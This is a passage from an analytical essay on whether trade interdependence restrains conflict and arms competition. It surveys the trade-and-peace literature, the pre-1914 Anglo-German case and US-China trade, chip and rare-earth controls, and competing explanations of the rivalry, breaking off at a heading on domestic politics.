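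Barbieri (1996), in *Economic Interdependence*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion using data from 1870 to 1938. She found that extensive trade ties made militarised disputes more likely, but found no effect on whether wars occurred. Peace through trade was most likely when the two countries depended on each other to a similar degree. The data covered 14,341 pair-years, with 270 disputes and only 14 wars, so the study had little chance of detecting an effect on war unless it was very large. The result for disputes is much better supported.

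The strongest recent evidence suggests that trade reduces conflict. *The "Peace Dividend" of International Trade* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests this using data from 1962 to 2014 and the spread of air freight. Philip Luck and Christopher Meissner, who co-wrote the study, explain the method in CSIS's *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*. A ship from Lithuania to Iraq has to travel 14,000 kilometres, while a plane flies less than 3,000. Germany and Norway already had a short sea route, so air freight made little difference to them. Pairs like Lithuania and Iraq therefore gained more trade for reasons unrelated to how well their governments got on. If their relations also became more peaceful, trade is the likely cause.

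The study found that doubling trade between a pair of states reduces their probability of militarised conflict by roughly 30 percent. That would lower a 2 percent annual chance of a dispute to 1.4 percent. The estimate was similar when based on a separate event in 1985, when the Soviet Union opened its airspace and shortened flights between Western Europe and East Asia. The effects were largest in East and Southeast Asia, and China was among the countries whose risk of conflict fell most.

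The 30 percent figure is an average over many pairs of countries, few of which include two great powers and even fewer of which are nuclear rivals. Most of the evidence also comes from countries connected by roundabout sea routes. Ships between Shanghai and Los Angeles already cross the Pacific fairly directly, so the United States and China probably contribute little to the result.

Gartzke thinks that researchers have focused too much on trade in goods. In a statistical test in *Investing in the Peace*, capital-market ties contribute to peace independently of trade and democracy. Investors can move money out of a country within hours of a threat, long before a factory loses an export order, so capital markets may provide clearer signals. *The Capitalist Peace* (Gartzke 2007) found that economic development, free markets and similar interests between states are all associated with fewer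 disputes, and that together they account for the effect usually credited to democracy. On this view, extensive trade between two governments with conflicting aims and tightly controlled capital markets might do relatively little for peace.

### Why the studies disagree

The results depend partly on how researchers measure interdependence. Oneal and Russett compare trade between two countries with the size of their economies, while Barbieri compares it with their total trade. Suppose a fairly closed country has an economy of $1,000 billion and trades $20 billion, half of it with one neighbour. Trade with that neighbour is 50 percent of the country's total trade but equals 1 percent of its economy. A more open country with an economy of the same size might trade $800 billion, including $80 billion with one partner. Trade with that partner is 10 percent of its total trade but equals 8 percent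 of its economy. The first country looks more dependent on its partner by Barbieri's measure, while the second looks more dependent by Oneal and Russett's.

Oneal and Russett's measure seems better for testing whether the prospect of losing trade deters leaders, because losing 8 percent of the economy hurts more than losing 1 percent. Barbieri's may be better for testing whether a country has alternatives, which matters if a partner threatens to cut trade. *Assessing the Liberal Peace with Alternative Specifications* (Russett and Oneal 1999) responded to a later article by Barbieri and other critics, using data from 1950 to 1992, and concluded that trade still reduces conflict.

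Results also depend on which country pairs a study includes. Oneal and Russett's 1997 study used "politically relevant" pairs, generally neighbours and pairs that include a major power. Including all pairs adds thousands like Bolivia and Nepal, which hardly trade and have no opportunity to fight. Neighbours trade and quarrel a lot, so trade can appear to cause disputes if a study does not fully account for distance.

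Good relations may also increase trade. *Rivalries, War, and Trade* (Garfinkel, Linask and Zylkin, 2025) found that between 1950 and 2019, countries that saw each other as military threats could trade significantly less, even when they were not at war. Some of the peace that earlier studies credited to trade may therefore have come from good relations, which also increased trade. Feng and colleagues' study deserves more weight than the older ones mainly because it relies on the length of sea routes, which disputes between governments do not change. Trade probably reduces militarised disputes on average, but how much it restrains two rival great powers is far less certain.

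### When leaders expect to lose their markets

Realists such as Waltz and Mearsheimer think dependence can cause war, because a country that relies on foreign oil or metal has a reason to seize the source before someone cuts it off. In Copeland's *trade expectations* theory, whether this danger outweighs the benefits of trade depends on whether leaders think they will keep their access.

Suppose continued trade is worth 100 to a country and losing it would cost 150, because factories would close and the economy would have to adjust. If leaders see a 90 percent chance that trade will continue, its expected value is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 150, or 75. If they see only a 50 percent chance, it is 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 150, or −25. With these numbers, the value turns negative once the chance of continued trade falls below 60 percent.

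The two countries may trade the same amount today, so a study that measures current trade would treat them as equally interdependent, even though one has a good reason to preserve the relationship and the other has started to fear it. The United States and the Soviet Union, by contrast, traded little, but Copeland thinks American hints that trade would soon grow helped produce the détente of 1971–73 and the better relations of the late 1980s.

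The theory also addresses why Germany and Japan sought war in the 1930s but not in the 1920s. Their heavy dependence on imported raw materials in the 1930s fits the realist view, but they had depended on them even more in the 1920s. Copeland argues that protectionism had since destroyed their confidence in future supplies.

Even if leaders expect trade to have a negative value, war makes sense only if it looks better than the alternatives. If they expected to lose 1,000 in a war, they would rather accept a loss of 25 from trade, or spend some money on stockpiles and new suppliers. Leaders of nuclear-armed states, especially, could become very pessimistic about trade and still want to avoid war, while using that pessimism to justify a larger navy or arsenal. In Copeland's terms, falling expectations could then lead to an arms race without leading to war.

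Copeland (2015) examines 40 periods of great-power crisis or war between 1790 and 1991 and finds support for his theory in 86.7 percent of the cases he counts. Fordham gives good reasons to distrust that number. Copeland studies only crises, wars and the years leading up to them, so he leaves out long peaceful relationships, such as that between Britain and the United States after 1896. If trade helped keep those relationships peaceful, his book underestimates how often trade has that effect. Copeland also covers some cases in only a few sentences, and counts China as a great power in the Opium War but not in the Korean War.

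Fordham still accepts the central idea, but thinks it improves the older opportunity-cost argument more than it replaces that argument. The cost of war includes the trade a country would otherwise have had in later years, and current trade is only a rough guide to how much that would be.

### Britain and Germany before 1914

The First World War is the standard objection to the theory that trade prevents war. Europe's powers were trading at unprecedented levels when they went to war, and Britain was Germany's largest export market. Angell answered that leaders had misunderstood their own interests. That may be true, but it makes the theory very hard to test, since any war between trading partners could be explained as a mistake.

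Copeland thinks German leaders went to war because they expected their access to markets and raw materials to get worse. Unlike simple realism, this explains why Germany could depend heavily on trade for thirty years without starting a great-power war. Engelsberg Ideas' *Did globalisation cause the First World War?*, a review of William Mulligan's *The Fraying Bonds of Peace*, likewise warns that trade and financial links can be a source of tension. But a war against Britain was bound to cut Germany off from its best customer and expose it to a naval blockade. For Copeland to be right, German leaders would have had to expect a short war, British neutrality or gains large enough to make up for the loss.

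*Trading on Preconceptions* (Gartzke and Lupu, 2012) argues that trade did help prevent war between highly interdependent powers before 1914. In the preceding decades, these powers generally settled their crises without bloodshed, as they did over Morocco in 1905–06 and 1911. Crises among the less interdependent powers of Eastern Europe regularly turned violent. The First World War began in that region, between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, and spread west through alliances. The western powers had strengthened those alliances, which left important decisions to partners with much less to lose economically.

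This explains well where the war started, but it is less convincing about Germany. Germany was one of the integrated powers, but its trade did not stop it from encouraging Austria-Hungary and then invading Belgium and France. Its alliance helps explain why it became involved. Trade probably made war between the western powers less likely in any given crisis, but not enough to prevent it when they believed their alliances and security were at stake.

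These readings all concern the outbreak of war, but Britain and Germany had also been in an arms race for most of the previous sixteen years. Germany began building a large battle fleet in 1898, with Britain in mind as the main opponent, and Britain responded with more and better battleships. The naval race eased after 1912, mainly because Germany needed the money for its army. Even if Gartzke and Lupu are completely right about the peaceful settlement of crises, heavy trade did not stop Britain and Germany from racing for more than a decade while they were at peace.

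### Does trade restrain arms competition?

The studies by Oneal and Russett, Barbieri, and Feng and colleagues cannot show whether trade restrains nuclear competition, because building weapons does not count as a militarised dispute. China could dig 320 silos and the United States could put thousands of interceptors into orbit without adding one dispute to the data. If trade prevented every war between them while both arsenals doubled, the result would still count as a complete success for trade by the measure these studies use.

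Trade may also deter war more than it deters arming. War usually interrupts trade, so a government that starts one gives up the benefits of trade. But a government can usually build missiles while still exporting to its rival, unless the rival makes access to its market depend on restraint.

Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig (2025), in *The Fragmentation Paradox*, provide a model in which this difference appears. Two leaders bargain over a dispute, and each knows privately how badly a war would hurt. War can happen because each side has a reason to understate its own losses in order to get a better deal. The chance of a peaceful settlement is

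(combined cost of war ÷ spread of private information)^2

up to a maximum of 100 percent. Trade raises the cost of war and so makes a settlement more likely. If the chance has only just reached 100 percent and a loss of trade then lowers the combined cost by 5 percent, the chance falls to about 90 percent.

Mayer and colleagues apply this to the United States and China and conclude that cutting trade ties can raise the risk of war. The size of that effect depends on how much private information they assume. They could not measure this directly, so they set it at the highest level at which a peaceful settlement was still certain in 2018. With less private information, some trade could disappear without raising the risk.

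A conventional war would have cost Americans an estimated 14.4 percent of their consumption in 2014, when the figure peaked. Trade ties accounted for only about 1.3 percentage points of that, and wartime damage to production accounted for most of the rest. In a nuclear war, the share due to trade would be tiny. Trade is therefore more likely to discourage a limited confrontation, where the other losses are small, than to add much to the fear of nuclear war.

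In an extension of the model that adds military strength, the chance of peace stays the same, but the stronger country gets a larger concession for keeping the peace. The model takes each country's strength as given. If governments could choose it, both would have a reason to arm for a better bargain, even while trade was keeping them out of war. A 2025 working paper, *Trade Interdependence, Arming and the Choice between War and Peace*, treats arming as a choice and finds that countries may need weapons to support a peaceful settlement that preserves trade.

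*Arming in the Global Economy* (Garfinkel, Syropoulos and Yotov, 2019) directly tests how trade affects arming. It starts from two countries that both want a resource such as an oil field. If one of them arms and takes more of the oil, its rival can produce less. When the two trade with each other, the winner has to pay more for the goods it buys from the rival, which makes arming less attractive. When they sell the same product to a third country, the winner gets the oil and also weakens a competitor. Trade with a rival should therefore reduce arming, while trade with friends can increase it.

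They tested this on the military spending of 64 countries from 1986 to 1997. Among countries with strategic rivals, those that exported more to their rivals spent less on their armed forces, and those that exported more to friendly countries spent more. Both results held when the researchers used earlier trade figures and other methods to reduce the risk that military spending was affecting trade. Countries without rivals also spent more when they traded more, which the theory does not explain.

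The study is evidence that trade sometimes restrains military competition, but it is much weaker evidence about nuclear weapons. It measures total military spending, which can fall even as a government spends more on missiles, if it cuts its army by more. The period studied includes the end of the Cold War, when many rivalries and budgets were changing at once, though the study allows for worldwide trends. Its explanation concerns seizing resources, but a country that fears a first strike wants more missiles even if it has no wish to take anything. Large economies also trade heavily with both rivals and friends, so the effects of trade with each could cancel out.

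Trade can also pay for weapons. *Microchips and sneakers* argues that the peaceful effect of trade can disappear when a weaker country becomes better at turning its gains into military power. The type of goods matters, as the title suggests, because advanced chips help a country build weapons far more than shoes do. A government worried about this may restrict the trade its rival values most, and the rival's expectations of future trade will fall, as Copeland would predict.

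The most promising way for trade to limit nuclear competition is to make governments less hostile to each other. Feng and colleagues found that more trade significantly reduces the probability that two governments see each other as threatening rivals. China's calm about American missiles in the 1980s suggests that lower hostility can matter a great deal. But trade would have to prevent or soften the hostility early, because once two governments see each other as enemies, they can keep trading to avoid the economic loss and keep building missiles in case the relationship gets worse.

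## Has trade restrained US-China rivalry or become a means of pressure?

Goods trade between the United States and China peaked in 2022. By then the two governments had been imposing tariffs on each other's products for four years, and China was building missile silos in three deserts. The U.S. Census Bureau and U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis (2023), in *U.S. International Trade in Goods and Services, December and Annual 2022*, put that year's trade at $690.6 billion. Their release for 2025 shows $414.7 billion, 40 percent less.

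| US goods trade with China ($ billion) | Exports | Imports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 120 | 539 | 659 |
| 2022 | 154 | 537 | 691 |
| 2024 | 143 | 439 | 582 |
| 2025 | 106 | 308 | 415 |

The 2018 figures come from China Briefing's *US-China Trade in Goods Hits New Record in 2022*, and the 2024 figures are calculated from the changes the two agencies reported for 2025. China's share of US goods trade fell from about 13 percent in 2022 to about 7 percent in 2025.

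Feng and colleagues estimated how trade affects the risk of militarised disputes. If their estimate also holds when trade falls, a 40 percent drop in trade would raise that risk by about 30 percent, for example from 2 percent a year to 2.6 percent. This is at best a rough guide for two great powers.

The official figures for 2026 show no clear recovery in trade. The American goods deficit with China was $15.2 billion in July, according to the agencies' release for that month, compared with a monthly average of $16.8 billion in 2025. Total trade could still have grown, since a deficit is only the gap between imports and exports. China Daily's *Sino-US trade rebound lifts global outlook* (2026) described renewed momentum that month. But trade would have to grow by two-thirds from its 2025 level to match its 2022 level.

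Direct trade figures probably exaggerate how far the two economies have separated. American imports from Vietnam rose by $57 billion in 2025, and some of those goods contain Chinese parts. China has also found other customers. Its total exports grew at double-digit rates in 2026, led by chips and AI hardware, according to China Briefing's *China's Exports in 2026* (2026).

Financial ties have weakened too. China's holdings of US government bonds fell from a peak of about $1.3 trillion in 2013 to below $700 billion in late 2025, according to US Treasury data. Gartzke's argument about capital markets and peace concerns private investors, who can pull their money out at the first threat. A central bank selling bonds slowly over twelve years sends a much weaker signal.

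### From tariffs to the truce

President Trump began imposing tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018, complaining of unfair trade practices, and China retaliated. Tariffs made goods more expensive without banning their sale, but in October 2022 the Biden administration barred Chinese buyers from the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The aim was to keep the technology from China's military, according to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk's *算力缺口「相當大」！* (2026).

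In April 2025 both governments raised their tariffs above 100 percent, then lowered them after talks in May. The autumn crisis began in late September, when Washington extended its technology export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. On 9 October Beijing announced much wider controls on *rare earths*, a group of 17 metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons. The next day Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff on all Chinese goods.

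Both sides retreated within three weeks. *Lines of Power* (2025), a Fair Observer commentary, reports that markets swung sharply and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent advised restraint, while China's commerce ministry promised to enforce its controls in a "prudential and moderate" way. Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed to delay the new American tariffs and the Chinese controls for a year. Washington halved a 20 percent tariff it had imposed over fentanyl, and Beijing promised to buy at least 25 million tonnes of American soybeans annually for three years, compared with 34 million in 2020.

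At their Beijing summit in May 2026, the two leaders tried to make the truce more durable. The Chinese magazine Caijing's *中美关系再平衡* (2026) lists economic results including a government-to-government board of trade, a board of investment and a Chinese purchase of 200 Boeing aircraft. The two sides also addressed rare-earth exports and an extension of the truce. They agreed in principle to discuss tariff cuts on at least $30 billion of goods from each country. At 2025 levels, that would cover about a tenth of China's exports to the United States and more than a quarter of its imports from the United States.

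The United States and China had still not settled their disputes over chips, AI and Taiwan. Newtalk reports that on 16 November 2026, while Trump was travelling in Asia, Washington announced further limits on China's access to advanced chips. Trump and Xi both attended a summit in Shenzhen three days later.

### How control of a hub becomes power over others

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman call this use of economic ties *weaponized interdependence*, in a 2019 article of that name. They observe that most global networks route payments, data or components mainly through a few hubs, because new users prefer the hubs that others already use. A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). Their best-known example is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use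 for international payments. American agencies studied SWIFT's records to trace terrorist money, and SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012.

Advanced chips fit this description well. The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips that train AI, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures them using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make. Because American technology is used at nearly every stage, Washington claims authority over the chips under its *foreign direct product rule*, even when a foreign company makes them abroad. The rule lets the United States cut off access to a hub outside its territory, provided the Dutch and Taiwanese governments cooperate. Export licences also give Washington some ability to monitor where chips go, because applicants have to name the final user.

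Newtalk reports that Chinese companies get around US chip controls by renting time on Nvidia chips in Malaysia and other countries, a loophole that the November rules are meant to close. A Reuters review found over $3 billion of Chinese computing projects that used restricted Nvidia chips, according to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026). This access makes the controls less effective, but it also shows how much Chinese buyers still want American chips.

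Rare earth supply is most concentrated at the refining stage. Several countries mine the ores, but China does 92 percent of the world's refining, according to Fair Observer. China's October 2025 rules claimed authority over foreign products containing even trace amounts of material processed in China. Rush Doshi, a former National Security Council official, described them as a version of the American rule "with Chinese characteristics". China also asks foreign buyers seeking licences what the metals are for, which could teach Beijing a good deal about Western arms production.

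The value of US-China trade is a poor measure of each country's power to hurt the other by withholding goods. If a $40,000 car needs $200 of magnets, a government that withholds $1 million of magnets can stop production of 5,000 cars worth $200 million. Total trade could therefore fall by 40 percent without reducing that power.

China's hold on rare earth refining may not last as long as the US hold on advanced AI chips. To replace Nvidia's chips, China would have to master several technologies in which it is still behind. Western companies already know how to refine rare earths, and mostly stopped because China did it more cheaply. But new refineries need money, time and protection from low Chinese prices, and dependence on China has lasted longer than many people expected. Japan started looking for other suppliers after a Chinese cutoff in 2010, and fifteen years later China still dominated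 refining.

### Why did both governments back down?

In Caijing's reading, the 2025 truce came after each government had discovered how much the other could hurt it. The magazine describes the later summit as an adjustment by two countries that distrust each other but depend on each other economically, after both had been harmed. Tu Xinquan, a trade specialist at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, told the magazine that China had withstood the US trade offensive and that the two had reached a stalemate, which might be fairly stable while Trump is president.

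On the other reading, both governments wanted time to become less vulnerable. A truce lets American companies build refineries and Chinese companies improve their chips. Whichever side reduces its vulnerability first will have less reason to keep the truce.

The US and Chinese governments may have stopped escalating in October 2025 because they feared mutual harm, or because they wanted time to become less dependent on each other. The best evidence is what they did afterwards. If mutual harm was the main restraint, they should have avoided provoking each other and let trade recover, whereas if they were buying time, they should have kept reducing their dependence wherever they could do it safely.

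On ordinary trade, the United States and China have mostly behaved as they would if trade restrained their rivalry. They extended the truce, created boards to handle disputes and discussed lower tariffs. AsiaOne reports that in November 2026 the Trump administration was considering making American companies disclose their use of Chinese AI models, partly because new restrictions might anger Beijing or American industry. The decision is small, but it shows officials weighing China's reaction before they act.

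In technology, the evidence better fits the view that trade has become a means of pressure. Fair Observer notes that the draft of China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 emphasised strategic autonomy in science and technology. According to ChinaTechNews (2026), *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*, an investigation by the US House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, concludes that Beijing wants to control the whole AI supply chain, partly to withstand foreign pressure. The committee is openly hostile to the Chinese government, but its conclusion is close to what the draft plan proposed.

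American policy on chips has been less consistent. In 2025 Washington allowed limited sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue. Fair Observer calls this a "keep them addicted" strategy, because it gives Chinese companies enough American chips to stay dependent on them. The strategy works only if Beijing lets the companies stay dependent and Washington keeps selling. By November 2026 the United States was tightening its limits again, and Nvidia said it would stop shipping even the older data-centre chips it was allowed to sell in China.

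The truce therefore looks like real restraint over tariffs while both sides keep trying to depend less on each other. The harm they suffered in 2025 probably caused both the restraint and the effort to reduce dependence. A government that has just learned that its rival can stop its car factories has as much reason to find another supplier as to avoid another fight.

### Are the stabilising links gone?

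Cornell economist Eswar Prasad argues that the economic links that used to stabilise US-China relations are gone. For decades, disputes over Taiwan or human rights were easier to contain because both countries were getting richer from trade, and American companies lobbied for good relations with Beijing. Now the two countries fight over trade as well.

The decline in American exports supports part of this. China Daily's *Falling exports to China take toll on US businesses, jobs* (2026) describes a report in which the US-China Business Council warned that the loss of Chinese customers could do lasting damage. The council represents companies that want to trade with China, and China Daily belongs to the Chinese state, so neither is neutral. But the warning is plausible, and a company that has lost its Chinese customers for good has little reason to lobby for better relations.

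Trade still restrains US-China rivalry to some degree. The strongest evidence is from October 2025, when each government gave up a measure it had announced or threatened only three weeks earlier. The two countries traded over $1.1 billion of goods a day that year, and executives from 17 well-known American companies, including Apple, Boeing and Goldman Sachs, went to Beijing with Trump in May 2026. Fair Observer argues that neither economy can fully disengage, because the United States needs Chinese materials and China needs American capital and technology.

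Trade ties mostly restrained economic conflict. Neither government was about to go to war in October 2025, so the trade truce is weak evidence that trade would prevent a war. It does show that leaders on both sides change course when the losses are large and immediate. A blockade of Taiwan would threaten far larger losses, though leaders might also care far more about the outcome.

The prospect of losing trade with the United States did not stop China's nuclear build-up. China dug most of the silos in the years when that trade was reaching its record. The trade war can't have started the build-up either, since on Zhang's account China set the scale of its new force in 2015–16, before Trump's first tariffs. Tariffs and chip controls may have contributed to the later acceleration, since Zhao links Xi's growing urgency to worsening relations with the West, and these restrictions were part of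 the cause.

The truce did not visibly slow either programme. The economic results of the May summit cover aircraft, beef and tariffs, but do not limit missiles or interceptors. Two months later China tested a submarine-launched missile at full range, while the United States continued with Golden Dome. Each government could keep building without risking the soybean sales, because the other had never made trade conditional on nuclear restraint.

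Washington could try to set such a condition, but its experience with economic pressure is not promising. *The US Is Badly Losing Its Trade War with China* (Lincicome, 2026) argues that American restrictions since 2018 have barely changed China's course while costing American companies and consumers a lot. Lincicome writes for the Cato Institute, which favours free trade, but the growth of China's exports and arsenal since 2018 is consistent with this argument. If tariffs did not make China change its industrial policy, economic pressure seems unlikely to make it give up missiles it considers necessary for its survival.

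### How fear about military AI cuts trade

Chip controls have had a clearer effect than tariffs. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission published its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* on 18 November 2026. According to AsiaOne, the commission found that China's military is seeking Nvidia's advanced chips for AI-enabled weapons because Chinese chips, such as Huawei's Ascend series, still trail them. Newtalk reports that the commission also described China's shortage of computing power as considerable and attributed it mainly to American export controls.

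The commission was likely to find security risks in trade with China because Congress created it to look for them, but its evidence from purchase records is harder to dismiss. Between 2019 and 2025, units linked to the Chinese military repeatedly sought Nvidia's A100, H100, H800 and H200 chips for cybersecurity, AI development and nuclear simulation. The records show what the units tried to buy, though they did not necessarily receive all of it.

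Nuclear simulation probably has little to do with the size of China's arsenal. Weapons designers use it to predict how a warhead will behave without exploding one, and China had completed the warhead designs for its build-up by 1996. Better chips for simulation might help China design new warheads or check old ones, but they would not help it find American submarines.

According to Newtalk, the commission also names bottlenecks that China has yet to overcome, including processor manufacturing, memory chips, chipmaking machines, and CUDA, the Nvidia software that many AI programmers rely on. Smuggling chips doesn't remove these bottlenecks, so the shortage could last for years.

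However, a national chip shortage is a poor guide to what China's military can do. Software that recognises a missile truck in a radar image is usually much smaller than the models behind chatbots, and a military with first claim on scarce chips could probably train it even if companies were running short. The controls are therefore better at slowing China's AI industry than at denying its military any particular tool.

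The shortage matters more for the long-term danger that Pimpale describes, because using AI to make satellites and interceptors cheap would take enormous computing power for years. If chip controls work well enough to extend the American lead from months to several years, they will also bring the United States closer to the position that Chinese military researchers fear. Stanciuc reports that Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told the *New York Times* that the American lead in advanced chips already adds to China's worry about its missiles.

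In this way, fear about AI can damage the trade that was supposed to calm it. Washington worries that China's military will use American chips, so it restricts their export. Chinese planners then have more reason to think that American AI will outpace their own and find their launchers. Beijing responds by smuggling chips, building its own and using rare earths to press for relief. American officials take the smuggling and the pressure as proof that the trade was dangerous, and tighten the controls. Each round also gives leaders on both sides less reason to expect trade to continue, which makes dependence dangerous according to Copeland's theory.

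Tariffs caused most of the damage to US-China trade after 2018. They applied to furniture and toys as well as electronics, for reasons that had little to do with AI or nuclear weapons. There is also no public evidence that either government wrote its export rules with missile tracking in mind. But the dispute over technology can spread to the rest of trade. In October 2025, an argument about blacklisted companies and rare earths led within two weeks to a US threat of a 100 percent tariff on all Chinese goods.

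Selling the chips freely might not reduce tensions either. Better Chinese AI could help China's missiles evade defences, which might reassure Beijing. But it could also help China look for American submarines, and the commission's report already has a chapter on Chinese efforts to narrow America's undersea advantage. Whether Washington restricts the chips or sells them freely, one of the two governments has more reason to fear for its deterrent.

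A seller can't tell what a chip will compute after delivery, which makes it hard to compromise by selling chips for civilian use only. The same chips could run a weather model or a missile simulation. According to Newtalk, Northwestern Polytechnical University, which is under American sanctions, recently obtained H200 chips and also rented computing power.

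## Does nuclear vulnerability explain the wider rivalry better than power, Taiwan or domestic politics?

The United States and China compete over missiles and chips, and they also argue about tariffs, Taiwan, human rights and the South China Sea. On the broad reading of the composite argument, nuclear insecurity drives these disputes or keeps them going. Other scholars trace them to China's growing power, to Taiwan and the American alliances in Asia, or to politics inside the two countries. The explanations differ on when the rivalry should have grown, where it should be most intense and what would ease it.

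| Main cause | When rivalry should grow | Where it should be most intense | What should ease it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear vulnerability | When new weapons or sensors threaten a second strike | Missiles, interceptors, submarines, military AI | Forces that both sides trust to survive |
| China's growing power | When China becomes rich enough to challenge the US in Asia | Anything that adds to power, including trade and technology | A long halt in China's growth |
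| Taiwan and US alliances | When Taiwan's status seems to be changing, or China gains the means to take it | Navies, air bases and conventional missiles in East Asia | A status quo both accept, or fewer US commitments |
| Domestic politics and ideology | When leaders or the public mood change | Human rights, technology, whatever wins support at home | Leaders who benefit from good relations |

The timing of the rivalry does not fit the nuclear explanation well. The American scholar David Lampton and the Chinese scholar Wang Jisi think the two countries moved from cautious engagement to tense rivalry in the early 2010s, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2026). By then, China's missiles had been vulnerable for decades, and its nuclear build-up had not started. In *The U.S.-China Nuclear Relationship*, testimony to a congressional commission, Talmadge (2021) says nuclear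 weapons were for decades largely peripheral to relations between the two countries.

Nuclear fear also explains only some areas of US-China competition. It can't explain most of the tariffs or China's pressure on the Philippines over maritime claims.

### Would China's growth be enough?

*The Inevitable Rivalry* (Mearsheimer, 2021) attributes the competition to China's growth, and its explanation does not depend on counterforce. It argues that a state is safest if it dominates its own region and prevents other states from dominating theirs, because no world government protects it and it cannot be sure what others intend. The United States has dominated the Americas since about 1900 and has helped stop four other powers from dominating Europe or Asia. A rich, populous country can build a strong military, so once China became rich, it would try to dominate Asia and the United States would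 try to prevent it.

Mearsheimer thinks China will be a stronger rival than the Soviet Union was. At its peak in the mid-1970s, the Soviet Union had slightly more people than the United States and an economy almost 60 percent as large. In 2021 China had four times as many people as the United States and an economy about 70 percent as large. If China had 3.7 times the American population in 2050 and half the American income per person, its economy would be about 1.8 times the size of the American economy.

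Andrew Nathan, a China specialist at Columbia University, doubts that China will reach even half of American income per person by then, because its population is ageing and its growth has slowed. But China has 3.7 times as many people, so it would need only 27 percent of American income per person to match the total size of the American economy. It had about 18 percent in 2021, according to Mearsheimer's figures.

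This explanation accounts well for why the competition extends to trade and technology, since both contribute to military power. It also fits the way President Biden continued the tougher policy that Trump began in 2017. It explains the timing less well. Mearsheimer writes that great powers are unwilling to let others grow stronger at their expense, yet by his own account four American administrations spent 25 years helping China do so. He blames liberal ideas and business lobbying, but if these can delay a rivalry for that long, the pressure to compete is easier to resist than his title suggests.

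In a talk on their forthcoming book, Mearsheimer and Byun (2026) add a reason why Washington should fear a China that dominated Asia. A power with no military rivals nearby can send its forces elsewhere. China could then support a hostile government in Latin America, so the United States would try to keep it busy in Asia. But Byun says that when 14 realist experts on American strategy met at a 2024 workshop, all except Byun and Mearsheimer thought a second regional hegemon would be moderately threatening at most.

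Many of the sceptics rely on nuclear deterrence. Byun quotes Glaser's view that the American homeland would remain highly secure even if the United States gave up its commitments in East Asia. On this view, nuclear weapons are a reason to compete less. Mearsheimer and Byun's argument does not require either country's arsenal to be vulnerable. If they are right, AI that exposed China's missiles would worsen a rivalry that would exist anyway.

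### A defence of engagement

Susan Thornton, who ran East Asia policy at the State Department until 2018, answers Mearsheimer in a debate that *Foreign Affairs* published as *A Rival of America's Making?* (Ikenberry, Nathan and colleagues, 2022). She credits engagement with helping to contain the Soviet Union and lifting hundreds of millions of Chinese people out of poverty. She also thinks it built barriers to war. In her view, a war would require diplomacy to break down, other governments to fail to stop the fighting, and leaders to ignore the economic damage, American voters and the risk of nuclear retaliation. She considers it exceedingly unlikely that all of these barriers would fail at once.

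Such barriers do not fail independently. A government that has decided to fight for Taiwan has already given up on diplomacy and accepted the loss of trade, and voters who oppose a distant war may support one after an attack on American sailors. If there were five barriers and each had an independent one-in-five chance of failing, all five would fail in about one in 3,000 crises. Because the failures are linked, the true chance is higher, though nobody can say by how much.

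Mearsheimer replies that he never called war inevitable. He thinks competition is inescapable and war is unlikely but possible. Since Thornton mostly argues that war is improbable, much of her case is compatible with his. Another participant, Sun Zhe of Columbia and Peking University, raises a stronger objection. Mearsheimer recommends strong conventional forces and rules to prevent incidents at sea, and Sun points out that this advice makes sense only if leaders' choices matter. Those choices clearly affect how dangerous the rivalry becomes, but that doesn't show they could end it. On that question, Sun mainly points to Chinese strategists who still want cooperation.

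The last of Thornton's barriers depends on both countries being able to retaliate after a first strike. She thinks they can, so in her view the rivalry has grown despite mutual vulnerability. If AI took away that ability, that barrier would weaken, but the disputes that might lead to war would be the same.

### Taiwan and the alliances

The dispute over Taiwan is older than China's nuclear weapons, so nuclear vulnerability can't have started it. The losing side in China's civil war retreated to the island in 1949, 15 years before China's first nuclear test, and Beijing has claimed it ever since.

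Nathan explains how the dispute over Taiwan can produce an arms race without counterforce. China wants to deter Taiwan from declaring independence, so it has built weapons that threaten the American aircraft carriers and bases that would help defend the island. The United States then needs better weapons to protect them, and the risk of war through miscalculation rises.

Taiwan alone does not explain when the rivalry arose, because Beijing and Washington also disagreed about the island in the 1980s and got on fairly well. The dispute and China's growth together explain much of the timing, and do so better than either alone. Mearsheimer writes that China always wanted to change the status quo in Asia, and that the American mistake was to let it become strong enough to try.

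American alliances bring the two countries' forces close together. In the same debate, John Ikenberry of Princeton recalls that Mearsheimer and other realists expected these alliances to end once the Soviet Union collapsed. They survived, so American forces stayed near China's coast. Without Taiwan and the alliances, the two countries, on opposite sides of the Pacific, would have much less to fight over.

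Withdrawal could therefore ease the rivalry more directly than any change in nuclear forces, but it might create new dangers. The Harvard political scientist Stephen Walt notes in *U.S.-China Relations for the 2030s* (Chivvis, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) that Japan and South Korea could easily acquire nuclear weapons if they felt they needed them. China might then have three nuclear-armed rivals in the Pacific instead of one.

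Taiwan remains the dispute that Xi raises most sharply. ABC News' *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan* (2026) reports that at the Shenzhen summit in November 2026 he warned of "great turbulence" if the United States stopped doing the right thing about the island. In May he had warned that the two countries could clash over it. Trump has delayed a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan that Congress approved in January, and has said it could be a negotiating chip. Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026) cites a report by the Chinese state news agency that Trump told Xi the United States does not support Taiwan's independence. Washington can evidently adjust its policy on Taiwan while both nuclear programmes continue.

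### Domestic politics and ideology

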